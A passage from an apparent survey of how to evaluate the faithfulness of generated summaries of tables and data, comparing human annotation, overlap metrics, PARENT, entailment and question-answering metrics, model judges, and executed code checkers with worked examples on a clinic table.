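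*Real-World Summarization* concludes that models cannot yet be fully trusted with this task. Newer models may well do better, and researchers already rely on them. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) reused Kasner and Dušek's data in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* and had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the output by type of error. People mainly validated those judgments.

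### When one label covers the whole summary

Many studies avoid the cost of span annotation by asking people whether a summary as a whole is faithful. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. So if each sentence gets a label *s* of 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful), the summary's label should be the lowest of them, min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ). Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people respond to something closer to the average. Suppose an editor corrected everything in the clinic summary except the claim about the new clinic. Its four sentences would have the labels 1, 1, 1 and 0. The minimum is 0, but the average is 0.75, and a reader might well call the summary faithful.

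Zhang and colleagues tested this on four collections of summaries of documents, not tables. People had already given each summary one label, and five open language models then judged it sentence by sentence. For all five models, the human labels correlated better with the average than with the strict rule on two of the collections. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

The models' own mistakes in judging sentences could produce the same pattern, since one false alarm changes the minimum completely but the average only slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person label 492 sentences, and found that the models made too few mistakes to explain the pattern. They also reviewed a sample of summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. Of the 78 flagged sentences, 61 were unfaithful.

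The bias may be weaker for tables, where a reader can look up each figure. But labeling sentences instead of whole summaries might not remove it, since Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they split single sentences into smaller claims. For example, a reader who corrects "up 60%" to "up 15%" could still accept the sentence "North grew fastest, up 15%", even though North did not grow fastest.

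### Why careful annotators disagree

Some disagreements are only about how to count errors. Suppose a summary says "North had 200 visits in 2025, up 33%", but both figures belong to East. The sentence contains either two wrong figures or one wrong name. Under Thomson and Reiter's rule of fewest changes, it counts as one wrong name, but other cases are harder. In one basketball report, a sentence gave a long list of statistics for "Dwyane Dragic", a player who does not exist. Two annotators assumed the sentence was about the same real player and marked seven errors, while the third chose a different player and marked nine.

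Instructions can settle disagreements about rounding by setting a tolerance, but a rule for "sharply" is harder to write. Most readers would probably agree that a rise of a third in visits to East is sharp, but they might disagree about North's 15%.

In the basketball reports, the vague word most often used wrongly was "led". A player with 25 points led in scoring, but a teammate with 22 points, ten assists and ten rebounds arguably led the team. The annotators still usually agreed when "led" was wrong. Thomson and colleagues also asked the four people who verified the 796 errors whether others might disagree with them, and for 88% of the errors all four said no. Game reports are mostly plain statistics, though, and people would probably disagree more about a business report with more interpretation. Thomson and colleagues consider vague words highly desirable, and would expect systems to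 use them with no more mistakes than human writers make.

Definitions don't always help annotators agree. Some took a basketball team's "frontcourt" to mean two players and others three, so they disagreed about whether a sentence was wrong. Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary but dropped it, partly because annotators who thought they knew a term might not look it up.

Whether an inference from outside knowledge counts as an error depends on the standard that annotators apply. If the data show only that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home, a report that places the game in Memphis is very probably true, but teams occasionally play home games elsewhere. Annotators would mark the location as an error every time if they checked it against the data, but rarely if they checked where the game was actually played. Whether a fact is "not checkable" can also depend on effort, because Thomson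 and Reiter use the category for facts that would take too long to look up as well as for those that nobody could verify.

*The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) examines existing classifications of hallucination and omission and proposes a stricter one based on formal logic.

In *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, Calò (2026) had people and language models annotate texts from several domains using a logic-based framework. Even with a precise definition, people reached only low to modest accuracy, depending on the domain, while the models showed potential for annotating on a larger scale. Calò's thesis also includes the survey of hallucination evaluations by Schmidtová and colleagues, which found that researchers often didn't report their annotation guidelines or how much annotators agreed. Without those details, a reader can't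 tell whether two studies with different error rates counted the same things.

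## How do automatic metrics score faithfulness, and where do they mislead?

Developers who change a system every week cannot pay people to annotate each new batch of summaries, so they usually rely on automatic metrics. Researchers judge a metric by how closely its scores correlate with human ratings. Most of the well-known metrics predate general-purpose language models, though researchers still report several of them.

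### Overlap with a reference text

The oldest metrics compare the output with a reference text and ignore the data. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts matching word sequences. If pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference text, then

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where b is a penalty for output that is too short. ROUGE-L, another common metric, uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

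Suppose the reference text for the clinic table begins "Visits rose 12.5% to 900". The faulty sentence "Visits rose 11% to 900" shares four of its five words with the reference. The correct sentence "The total grew from 800 to 900" shares only two of its seven, so both metrics would score the faulty sentence higher.

The reference text may also contain facts that aren't in the data. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, found this in 62% of the references in WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies and their fact boxes. One reference calls Michael Dahlquist a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the table doesn't mention the band. A made-up output that put Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead got a higher BLEU score (0.79) than the correct "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" (0.73).

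Dhingra and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of texts by 16 models. Among 13 closely related versions of one model, ROUGE correlated at −0.59 with people's preferences, so a developer who used it to choose settings would have tended to pick worse ones. BLEU's correlation was 0.41.

### Facts extracted from the text

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, proposed extracting the facts from a summary and looking them up. Their program, which they built for basketball reports, works in three steps:

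1. It finds every pair of a name and a number in the same sentence.
2. A classifier decides what the number measures, such as points or rebounds, or that the name and number are unrelated.
3. The program looks for the resulting record in the game statistics.

Precision is the share of extracted records that appear in the statistics. A second score measures how closely the set of extracted records matches the set from a human-written report, and a third measures how closely their order matches.

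BLEU was a poor measure of accuracy in these results. A simple system that inserted statistics into fixed sentences had a precision of 99% but a BLEU score below 7 out of 100, while the best neural system had a BLEU score of 14.5 and a precision of only 71%.

This method could catch the false statement "East had 240 visits in 2025" in a summary of the clinic table, because the table gives 200. But it can only check the claims it extracts. Wiseman and colleagues' classifier was over 90% accurate but recovered only about 60% of the relations that matched the statistics. Even the human-written reports scored 92%, and extraction errors may explain some of the shortfall.

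The method also needs a new extractor for each kind of data. The one Dhingra and colleagues trained for WikiBio had an F-score (which combines precision and recall) of only 35%. It was still good enough to rank whole systems, with correlations of about 0.75 with people's preferences.

### PARENT: credit for words in the reference or the table

Dhingra and colleagues designed their own metric, PARENT, for reference texts that don't match the data. It gives credit for a word sequence that appears in the reference text or seems to follow from the table. In the simplest version, the table's support for a sequence *g* is the share of its words that occur anywhere in the table:

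w(*g*) = (words of *g* found in the table) / (words in *g*)

If we leave aside repeated sequences, the precision for sequences of one length is

E = (1/N) × Σ [r(*g*) + (1 − r(*g*)) × w(*g*)]

where N is the number of such sequences in the output, and r(*g*) is 1 if *g* appears in the reference text and 0 if it doesn't. A sequence from the reference therefore gets full credit, and any other gets as much as the table supports.

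PARENT also measures recall, in two parts. One part compares the output with the reference text but gives little weight to sequences that the table doesn't support, so leaving out Silkworm barely lowers a system's score. The other measures how much of the table the output mentions. *ToTTo* (2020), which introduced the dataset of selected Wikipedia cells, uses a variant that counts only the selected cells, since a description of two cells shouldn't lose points for omitting the rest.

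PARENT ranked the Dahlquist examples correctly. Its scores also had a correlation of 0.91 with people's preferences across four very different systems, against 0.55 for BLEU. But these correlations average over many texts, which hides mistakes about single ones. When Dhingra and colleagues used PARENT to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, it was right only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

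The clinic table shows one source of such mistakes. PARENT gives "East had 240 visits" and "East had 200 visits" the same credit for matching the table, because both numbers appear somewhere in it. The relation extractor could detect a value copied from the wrong row, but PARENT cannot unless the reference text gives East's figure.

### Entailment and question answering

An entailment model estimates whether one passage follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, turned such a model into a metric that needs no reference text. They convert each fact in the source data into a sentence with a template, such as "The [attribute] of [name] is [value]". To find omissions, they test whether each sentence follows from the generated text. To find unsupported additions, they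 test whether the whole text follows from all the sentences together.

In their example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub by the river, and the text reads "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The first test shows that the text omits the pub, and the second that the data don't support the remark about children. The second test would probably also catch the new clinic in East, but it gives one result for the entire text and doesn't identify the faulty claim. The omission test suits only texts that should mention every fact, so a summary would fail it for leaving out a single cell.

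On restaurant descriptions, the metric agreed with a hand-written checking script in 93% of cases on whether the text was correct. It rejected some reasonable interpretations, such as "cheap" for a price below £20. Its accuracy against expert labels was 98% for the output of one system but only 70% for descriptions written by people, whose wording varied more. On a second dataset, Dušek and Kasner reviewed 100 cases in which the metric disagreed with crowdworkers and judged the metric correct in 42.

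Question-answering metrics compare a text with its source data one question at a time. *Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) uses one model to write questions about the data and another to answer them from the generated text. It then does the reverse, with questions about the text and answers from the data. The final score is the average similarity between the expected and actual answers. The metric compares meanings instead of exact words, so "French" can match "France". This is risky with numbers, since "11%" and "12.5%" may also look similar.

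Data-QuestEval had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings of meaning on WebNLG, a dataset of short descriptions of a few facts each, compared with 0.64 for PARENT and 0.51 for BLEU. On WikiBio, which has larger and messier tables, Data-QuestEval was the only metric with a statistically significant correlation, but it was just 0.18.

Researchers can also use entailment and question-answering metrics to compare a summary with the reference text instead of the data, as Mahapatra and Garain generally did. Another of their metrics counts matching names of people, places and organizations. It would give the clinic summary the same score whether North's rise was written as 60% or 15%.

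### A closer match to the reference, but less faithful

Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, measured reference overlap and entailment separately. They mainly studied LLaDA, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters, which fills in a masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They gave it table cells from 500 ToTTo examples and varied how many sample descriptions the prompt included. They also fine-tuned a version of LLaDA on 5,000 examples.

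| Version of LLaDA | Samples in the prompt | BLEU | Mean entailment by the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 |
| Original | 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 24.2 | 0.36 |

The setup with the best BLEU score had less than half the entailment score of the setup with the worst BLEU score. The researchers annotated by hand 30 outputs from each version, generated with three samples in the prompt. They judged 47% of the original model's outputs faithful, but only 27% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model more often put a wrong name into an otherwise accurate sentence.

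The reference texts probably encouraged this. In one example, the input contained only the year 2016, the film *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn, but the reference text also named the actress, Alma Jodorowsky. The original model wrote that Maisie Williams played the role, and the fine-tuned one named Colin Hanks. Both wrote the right kind of sentence, but it requires a name that the input doesn't provide.

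Merimi and colleagues' results cover one dataset and models small enough to run on a laptop. The fine-tuned model's higher BLEU score was not statistically significant when they compared individual outputs, but the fall in entailment was significant when the prompt included one sample. The entailment score isn't a reliable measure of faithfulness either. GPT-2, a much older model, had an average entailment score of 0.30 in the setting where the annotators found none of its 30 outputs faithful.

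### XQDT: labels for each fact

Newer metrics try to show which fact is wrong. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, fine-tuned language models to compare a text with a list of facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The model labels every fact in the data as correct, incorrect or omitted, and lists any facts in the text that the data lack as extra. The scores follow from the counts:

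precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra)

recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted)

In the paper's example, the data contain five facts about Marie Curie. The text gives three of them correctly, gets the birthplace wrong, and leaves out the year of death. It also adds a move to Paris and a husband. Precision is therefore 3/6, or 0.50, and recall is 3/5, or 0.60.

The researchers made training examples by altering matching pairs of data and text. For example, they deleted a fact from the data so that the text contained an extra one, or replaced a name so that a fact became incorrect. On artificial errors like these, the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored about 97 out of 100 for omitted and incorrect facts but 79 for extra ones. Extra facts are harder because the model has to find them in the text and cannot copy them from the data.

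This version had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings of precision on WebNLG, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.1, which was given a prompt and the same labels, and 0.73 for the entailment metric. The advantage almost disappeared on another set of WebNLG ratings, where the correlations for individual texts were 0.63, 0.62 and 0.62. On restaurant descriptions, XQDT was worse than the entailment metric at finding additions, though people hardly agreed about those.

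XQDT's labels can also guide revisions. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues gave them to another language model and let it revise the output up to three times. When the task was to extract facts from text, this raised the F-score by up to 9.9 points. For text written from data, BLEU rose only from 53.8 to 53.9 at best, and PARENT from 65.6 to 65.8. These texts were already good before revision, and corrections are harder to make in free text than in a list of facts. The metrics for this experiment all used reference texts, so the results don't show whether the revised texts contained fewer errors.

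The definitions fit texts that restate facts better than texts that analyze them. In the clinic summary, only the total of 900 matches a fact in the table. If the other six claims count as extra, the precision is 1/7, or 0.14. A corrected summary without the new clinic would have six true claims, but five would still be extra, so the precision would be 1/6, or 0.17. The trained model might count fewer claims as extra than its definitions do, but its training data consisted of facts that a text either repeats or doesn't.

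### Fresh tables and metrics that disagree

Metric scores also depend on the test tables. To avoid tables that models may have seen in training, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025), in *FreshTab*, collected Wikipedia tables that first appeared between February and May 2025, after the tested models' training data ends. They compared the results with those on LoTNLG, an older set of tables that was already public when the models were trained.

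People marked errors in statements by four models about 50 tables from each set. They found 539 errors for the old tables, 444 for new tables with the same mix of subjects, and 480 for new tables spread evenly across sport, politics, culture and other subjects. The models tended to write simpler statements about the new tables, such as saying which qualifying group France was in instead of counting the episodes with ratings above a threshold, so the lower counts don't mean that the models understood those tables better.

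TAPAS and TAPEX, two entailment models trained on tables, gave different results. When the prompt specified the kind of statement to write, TAPAS scores were 8 to 12 points lower on the new tables for four of the six models, even with the same mix of subjects. TAPEX scores fell significantly only when the mix of subjects changed too. Overall, TAPAS scores correlated with human annotations at 0.12 and TAPEX scores at 0.11. Llama 3.3 70B, which received nearly the same instructions as the annotators, reached 0.53.

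### Model judges

A model judge receives the data, the text and instructions, and returns either a grade or a list of errors. It needs no reference text and can follow a detailed definition of an error, which helps explain why judges have replaced many older metrics. Judges still need a separate check for coverage, because a system can lower its error count by writing less. Song and colleagues used the average number of errors per text as their main score, so they also had the same two judges check how much of the data the texts covered.

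Judges can also become less useful as the systems they grade improve. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compares two judges, DeepSeek and GLM, with human labels on 220 WebNLG texts, 110 from T5-Large, an older fine-tuned model, and 110 from Nemotron-3-Ultra, a recent prompted model.

| System | Unfaithful texts found by people | Caught by DeepSeek | Caught by GLM | Kappa, DeepSeek | Kappa, GLM |
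|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

The paper explains that the judges agree where real errors exist and otherwise each raise their own false alarms. But people found nine unfaithful texts by Nemotron, and the judges missed almost all of them, perhaps because the remaining errors were subtler. The counts are small, but they show that simple agreement can mislead. They imply that DeepSeek agreed with people on 97 of the 110 texts for each system. For Nemotron, this was mostly because it accepted correct texts.

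### Data that a model may not believe

A model may write less faithfully when the data contradict what it learned in training. Li and Liu's study of invented sums of money left this question open. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They converted questions and answers about Czech and Slovak local knowledge into 1,023 sets of facts, then made two more versions of 912 of them. The counterfactual version replaces names, dates and other values with real ones of the same type, which makes the statements false. The fictional version uses invented names.

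Nine openly available models, from under two billion to 122 billion parameters, turned each set of facts into a sentence or two. They wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany. This produced more than 100,000 texts, too many for people to read, so a model judge graded each one for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Its instructions were to treat even absurd data as true and never to lower a grade for implausibility.

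To choose a judge, the researchers graded 540 texts themselves and adjusted the instructions until DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's grades matched theirs better. They then graded another 108 texts that had played no part in this tuning. They measured agreement with a weighted form of kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ (*i* − *j*)² O(*i*, *j*) / Σ (*i* − *j*)² E(*i*, *j*)

Here O(*i*, *j*) is the observed share of texts that the person graded *i* and the judge graded *j*, and E(*i*, *j*) is the share expected by chance. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

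| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning texts | Kappa, 108 new texts | Same grade, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.78 | 0.76 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.70 | 0.75 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 | 48% |

Claude's grades agreed most closely with people's, but it was too expensive to run on the full set, so the researchers used Kimi K3 as their main judge. Kimi's average grade was 4.49 for factual data, 4.46 for fictional data and 4.44 for counterfactual data. The gap between factual and counterfactual data was 0.049 points with Kimi and 0.177 points with DeepSeek, which graded the same texts. Language made a much larger difference, with Kimi's average falling from 4.87 in English to 3.46 in Upper Sorbian.

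Some errors do look like a model replacing the data with prior knowledge. When the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. But such errors were too rare to affect the averages much, and instructing the models to accept data that contradicted prior knowledge didn't help. The models may not have detected most of the false facts. When the researchers asked them to classify the data as factual, fictional or counterfactual, the best model was right 54% of the time, and the smallest ones did little better than chance.

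Anyone who had used only DeepSeek as a judge would probably have concluded that disbelief makes models clearly less faithful. Its grades on the tuning texts showed little sign of a problem, since 81% were within one point of the human grades. That figure and kappa both combine all three versions of the data, so neither shows whether a judge is harsher on one of them. The judges' estimates differ by 0.128 points. DeepSeek could produce that gap by taking just one extra point off about one in eight counterfactual texts, which is around 4% of all texts if the three versions are equally common. Many of those grades could still be within a point of the human grade.

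Tests on new texts showed that DeepSeek's agreement depended partly on the tuning, and adding a second judge showed how much the result depended on DeepSeek. A more direct test compares judge and human grades separately for each version. Kimi's grades were 0.35 points higher than people's for factual data but only 0.16 points higher for counterfactual data. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the 0.049-point penalty, so the penalty could come entirely from the judge. The researchers can't just subtract this difference from the penalty, because they deliberately included many difficult texts in the sample they graded. They conclude that any effect is small and hard to separate from the judge's bias.

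The cause of the bias is also unclear. Neither judge could reliably identify the counterfactual texts, and neither scored the texts it classified as counterfactual more harshly than people did.

### What each method can establish about a derived figure

North's growth rate should be 15%, not 60%, and neither number appears in the table. Only some of the methods could distinguish the right figure from the wrong one.

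| Method | Could it tell 15% from 60%? |
|---|---|
| Overlap with a reference text | Only if the reference text gives the 15%, and then the score differs by little more than one word |
| Relation extraction | No, because the table has no growth rates to compare with either figure |
| PARENT | Only through the reference text, because the table supports neither number |
| Entailment | Only if the model works out the growth rate itself |
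| Question answering | Only if the answering model works out the growth rate, and a similar wrong number may get partial credit |
| XQDT | Not by its definitions, under which both figures are extra |
| Model judge | Yes, if it picks the right cells, uses the right formula and calculates correctly |

Only the model judge can be prompted to do the calculation, but its verdict may then contain the same kinds of mistakes as the summary. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) reduces this risk by giving the judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the correct final answer along with the table. The judge decided whether a model had misread the table, and in one case it noted that the model had copied every value correctly and only miscalculated. Three annotators reviewed 100 of its verdicts and on average considered 92.67% of them correct. But the correct answer for a new summary isn't known in advance, and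 finding it requires doing the calculation, which a program can do more reliably than a judge.

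## Can a program check whether a summary is correct and complete?

An executed checker tests a claim by running a calculation on the source data. Queries can also produce the facts before a model starts writing, but here they run on the finished text. In recent systems, language models write the tests, and the procedure has four steps:

1. A model splits the summary into claims and replaces words such as "it" with the names they stand for.
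2. A model translates each claim into a test, usually a database query or a short Python function.
3. A computer runs the test on the data.
4. The system records the claim as supported, contradicted or not checkable.

For "Visits rose 11%", the test could be this function, where `df` holds the three regional rows of the clinic table:

```python
def check_total_growth(df, stated=11, tolerance=0.5):
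    before = df["visits_2024"].sum()
    after = df["visits_2025"].sum()
    actual = 100 * (after - before) / before
    if abs(actual - stated) <= tolerance:
        return "supported"
    return "contradicted"
```

The value of `actual` is 12.5, so the function returns "contradicted". Either 12% or 13% would be within the tolerance of half a percentage point.

### From a sentence to a test

*Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by their logical form, which largely determines how each can be tested. The table applies these categories to the clinic data.

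| Form | What the program tests | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | At least one row fits | "At least one region shrank" | True (South) |
| Universal | Every row fits | "Every region grew" | False (South) |
| Cardinal | A certain number of rows fit | "Two regions grew" | True |
| Proportional | A certain share of rows fit | "Most regions grew" | True |
| Ordinal | A group has a certain rank | "North grew fastest" | False (East did) |
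| Nested | A test of groups that contains a test of rows | "Every region had at least two months with over 30 visits" | Needs monthly data |

Lee and colleagues built their system for summaries of restaurant reviews and customer support messages. To check a claim that most reviews are positive, the system needs a language model to classify individual reviews, and ordinary code then counts them. The system also lists a minimal set of rows that justifies each verdict. For "Every region grew", that set would be South's row alone. On a small test of 32 claims, its verdicts had an F-score of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the best competing method.

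The translation step can go wrong even if every query runs correctly. Jo and colleagues wrote their tool before language models could write reliable queries, so it tries tens of thousands of candidate queries for one newspaper article. It favors queries whose results match the number in the text, because most published claims are correct. The tool still revealed errors in about a third of the 53 articles and other texts they tested. That preference is riskier for generated summaries. A wide enough search would include the division by the later total, and the false 11% would pass the check.

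Some checkers have no way to record that a claim is uncheckable. *RePanda* (2025) turns each statement into a query for pandas, a Python library for tables, and the result is either true or false, so neither verdict is correct for the claim about the new clinic in East. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) includes instructions with a third label, "not verifiable". The model has to choose that label itself, because running code on the table can't show what a missing column would have contained.

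### STAT-TO-TEXT: models that test their own statements

Eida and colleagues tested executed checkers on a task they call STAT-TO-TEXT. GPT-5.5 generated 100 tables on subjects such as health care, farming and sport, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns. Four open models then wrote 20 statements about each table, using words such as "all", "most" and "no". Each model also wrote Python functions to test its own statements, without seeing the cell values.

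| Model | Tables with a result | Statements that refer only to the table | Statements that passed the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 100% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78 | 96.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95 | 99.5% | 93.8% |

Some tables have no result because the model used up its tokens before writing any statements, or because the checker failed. GPT-OSS-20B has no result for 22 tables for these reasons. If those tables were harder than the rest, its 87.3% figure is too high.

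To measure the checkers' accuracy, people labeled 600 statements about 30 tables for each model. The checkers agreed with the human labels 91.2% of the time. Of the 211 disagreements, 172 were true statements that a checker rejected, and 39 were false statements that it accepted. Readers can calculate these numbers for each model from the published percentages.

| Model | True according to people | True statements rejected | False statements accepted | Agreement |
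|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 338 of 600 | 90 | 32 | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 452 of 600 | 46 | 4 | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 554 of 600 | 22 | 2 | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 579 of 600 | 14 | 1 | 97.5% |

Agreement is high for GPT-OSS-120B, but an editor who deleted all 34 statements the checker rejected would remove 14 true statements along with 20 false ones. As a model makes fewer errors, false alarms can become a larger share of what its checker flags.

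### Why checkers rejected true statements

Eida and colleagues describe four recurring faults, most of them in code by Llama 3.1 8B:

- **Counting a match as a violation.** One statement said that at least one corn farm used less than 645 kg of fertilizer. The checker found a farm that used 611 kg, listed it as a violation and returned "false".
- **Treating "most" as "all".** A checker rejected the statement that most employees had a rating of at least 4.0 because one employee had 3.8. The same fault would reject "Most regions grew" because South shrank.
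- **Contradicting its own explanation.** In at least eight cases the checker reported no violations but still returned "false".
- **Misreading "or".** One statement said that all the players in a table were guards, centers or forwards. Every player was one of these, but the checker listed all 15 as violations.

An editor could catch several of these faults by reading the explanation that each checker prints with its result. The corn farm, for instance, plainly satisfies the statement. If the checker returned only "true" or "false", the editor would have to read the code to find them.

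Withholding the cell values can cause mistakes. The clinic table has a row for each region and a row for the total, but the column headers don't show this. A checker that adds up the whole 2025 column gets 1,800 and rejects the true claim that visits reached 900. Giving the model a list of the row labels would help it avoid this mistake without revealing the figures.

### When the writer and the checker share a mistake

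A model that misunderstands a calculation may make the same mistake in its checker. If it uses the later total as the base in both places, the 11% passes the check.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes the same problem in software, where a program's tests can confirm its author's misunderstanding. Giving the tests to a second AI agent helps less if that agent reads the first one's code or explanations. Two agents running on the same model may also share some of its mistakes.

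Models seem to be lenient toward their own errors when they judge answers directly. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the model's own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a similar bias toward wrong solutions from models in the same family as the judge.

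These two studies tested a model's opinion of an answer, though, whereas in STAT-TO-TEXT the verdict comes from running code. A shared misunderstanding there would lead the checker to accept a false statement. The checker accepted 39 of the 477 statements that people considered false, or 8%, so the problem was fairly small. But most of the statements involved simple counts and comparisons, which are harder to misunderstand than a growth rate. Eida and colleagues also didn't have the models check each other's statements, which would have shown how many of the 39 came from self-checking.

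Self-checking also affects comparisons between models, because a low score can come from bad statements or a bad checker. The best and worst models were 48 percentage points apart according to their own checkers and 40 points apart according to people, though the ranking was the same in both cases.

Alternatively, several other models can do the checking. *T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) turns each numerical claim in a long report into a question. Three coding models answer it by writing and running code, and their answer counts only if at least two agree. The best of the 25 models tested scored about 54% on numerical accuracy. The vote reduces the harm from one faulty program, but the system discards any claim on which no two models agree. Those may well be the hardest claims, so the score could be biased toward easy ones.

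*MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, 2026) uses the same vote with SQL queries and a 1% tolerance. If that tolerance is relative, "Visits rose 13%" would fail when the exact figure is 12.5%, because the two differ by 4%. Lin and Tang separately reviewed 200 reports by hand and found invented or misplaced numbers in 38.5% of them.

### HalluTree: programs written in prose

Some systems described as executing programs don't run any code. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) checks summaries of news articles, meetings and other documents. GPT-4o splits a summary into claims and sorts them into three groups. It excludes opinions and general knowledge as unverifiable. Two small entailment models check the claims that the document directly supports or contradicts, and such a claim fails only if both reject it.

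For claims that need several steps of inference, GPT-4o writes what the researchers call a natural program, a numbered list of premises and conclusions in ordinary English. One example is the claim that SriLankan Airlines has an all-Airbus fleet apart from a discontinued air taxi service. GPT-4o finds that the document confirms the end of the air taxi service but has no information about the current fleet, and concludes that the claim is not supported. A reader can see which premise would have to change for the verdict to change.

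GPT-4o also carries out the steps, so this is a reasoning trace and not a verifiable intermediate computation.

HalluTree's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported summaries, was 74.6%. GPT-4o scored 72.6% when it judged the summaries directly, and the best baseline, a fine-tuned model that gives no explanation, scored 76.1%. Sending every claim through the inference route lowered HalluTree's score to 72.6%, so sorting the claims helped a little. Oomen and colleagues didn't test a version without the natural programs, so we can't tell whether those helped. None of the test data came from tables.

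### Measuring what a summary leaves out

A checker that tests only the claims in a text can't detect omissions. Eida and colleagues measured coverage as the share of table rows that at least one statement refers to, and every model scored at least 93%. But a single statement about all patients gives full coverage, because it refers to every row. Their example output includes the statement that all patients with a diastolic blood pressure of 70 have arthritis, which is true but of little use because only one patient has that reading.

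Measuring coverage properly requires a list of the facts that matter. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) created these lists for decisions in Formula 1 races, such as when a driver should stop for new tires. Fixed rules extract the facts from official timing data. For a driver's tire strategy, the list includes the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the changes of tire type and the finishing position.

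Models received the data and explained each decision in English, Spanish or Portuguese. A language model then extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program compared them with the data. The scores are:

precision = supported claims / all claims

coverage = listed facts stated correctly / all listed facts

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, and it is low if either one is low.

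| Model | English: precision | Coverage | F1 | Portuguese: precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
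| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |

In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision but the lowest F1, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision but the highest F1. Santillana concludes that precision alone rewards models for leaving things out. But this reversal in rankings depends partly on small differences. GPT-5.5 was 0.001 less precise than Grok and came second on F1, and the five lowest F1 scores were within 0.04 of each other.

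The ranking changed less in English, where Claude, the most precise model, fell only to second place. A content filter blocked about a third of the English test cases for Grok and DeepSeek, so the models' English scores don't all cover the same cases.

Santillana repeated the test with American weather forecasts, where the list for each forecast covers the temperature, wind, chance of rain and state of the sky. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision of five models, at 0.864, but the best F1, because it covered 85% of the facts while the other four covered about half.

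### Asking for completeness

The models might have omitted facts because the first prompt hadn't asked for all of them. Santillana therefore tried a second prompt in English that asked for every fact the data supported.

| Model | Coverage, normal prompt | Coverage, prompt for every fact |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.42 | 0.52 |
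| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Mean coverage fell, and only two of the five models improved. Average precision rose from 0.84 to 0.87. Santillana's explanation is that the models wrote more without adding the important facts.

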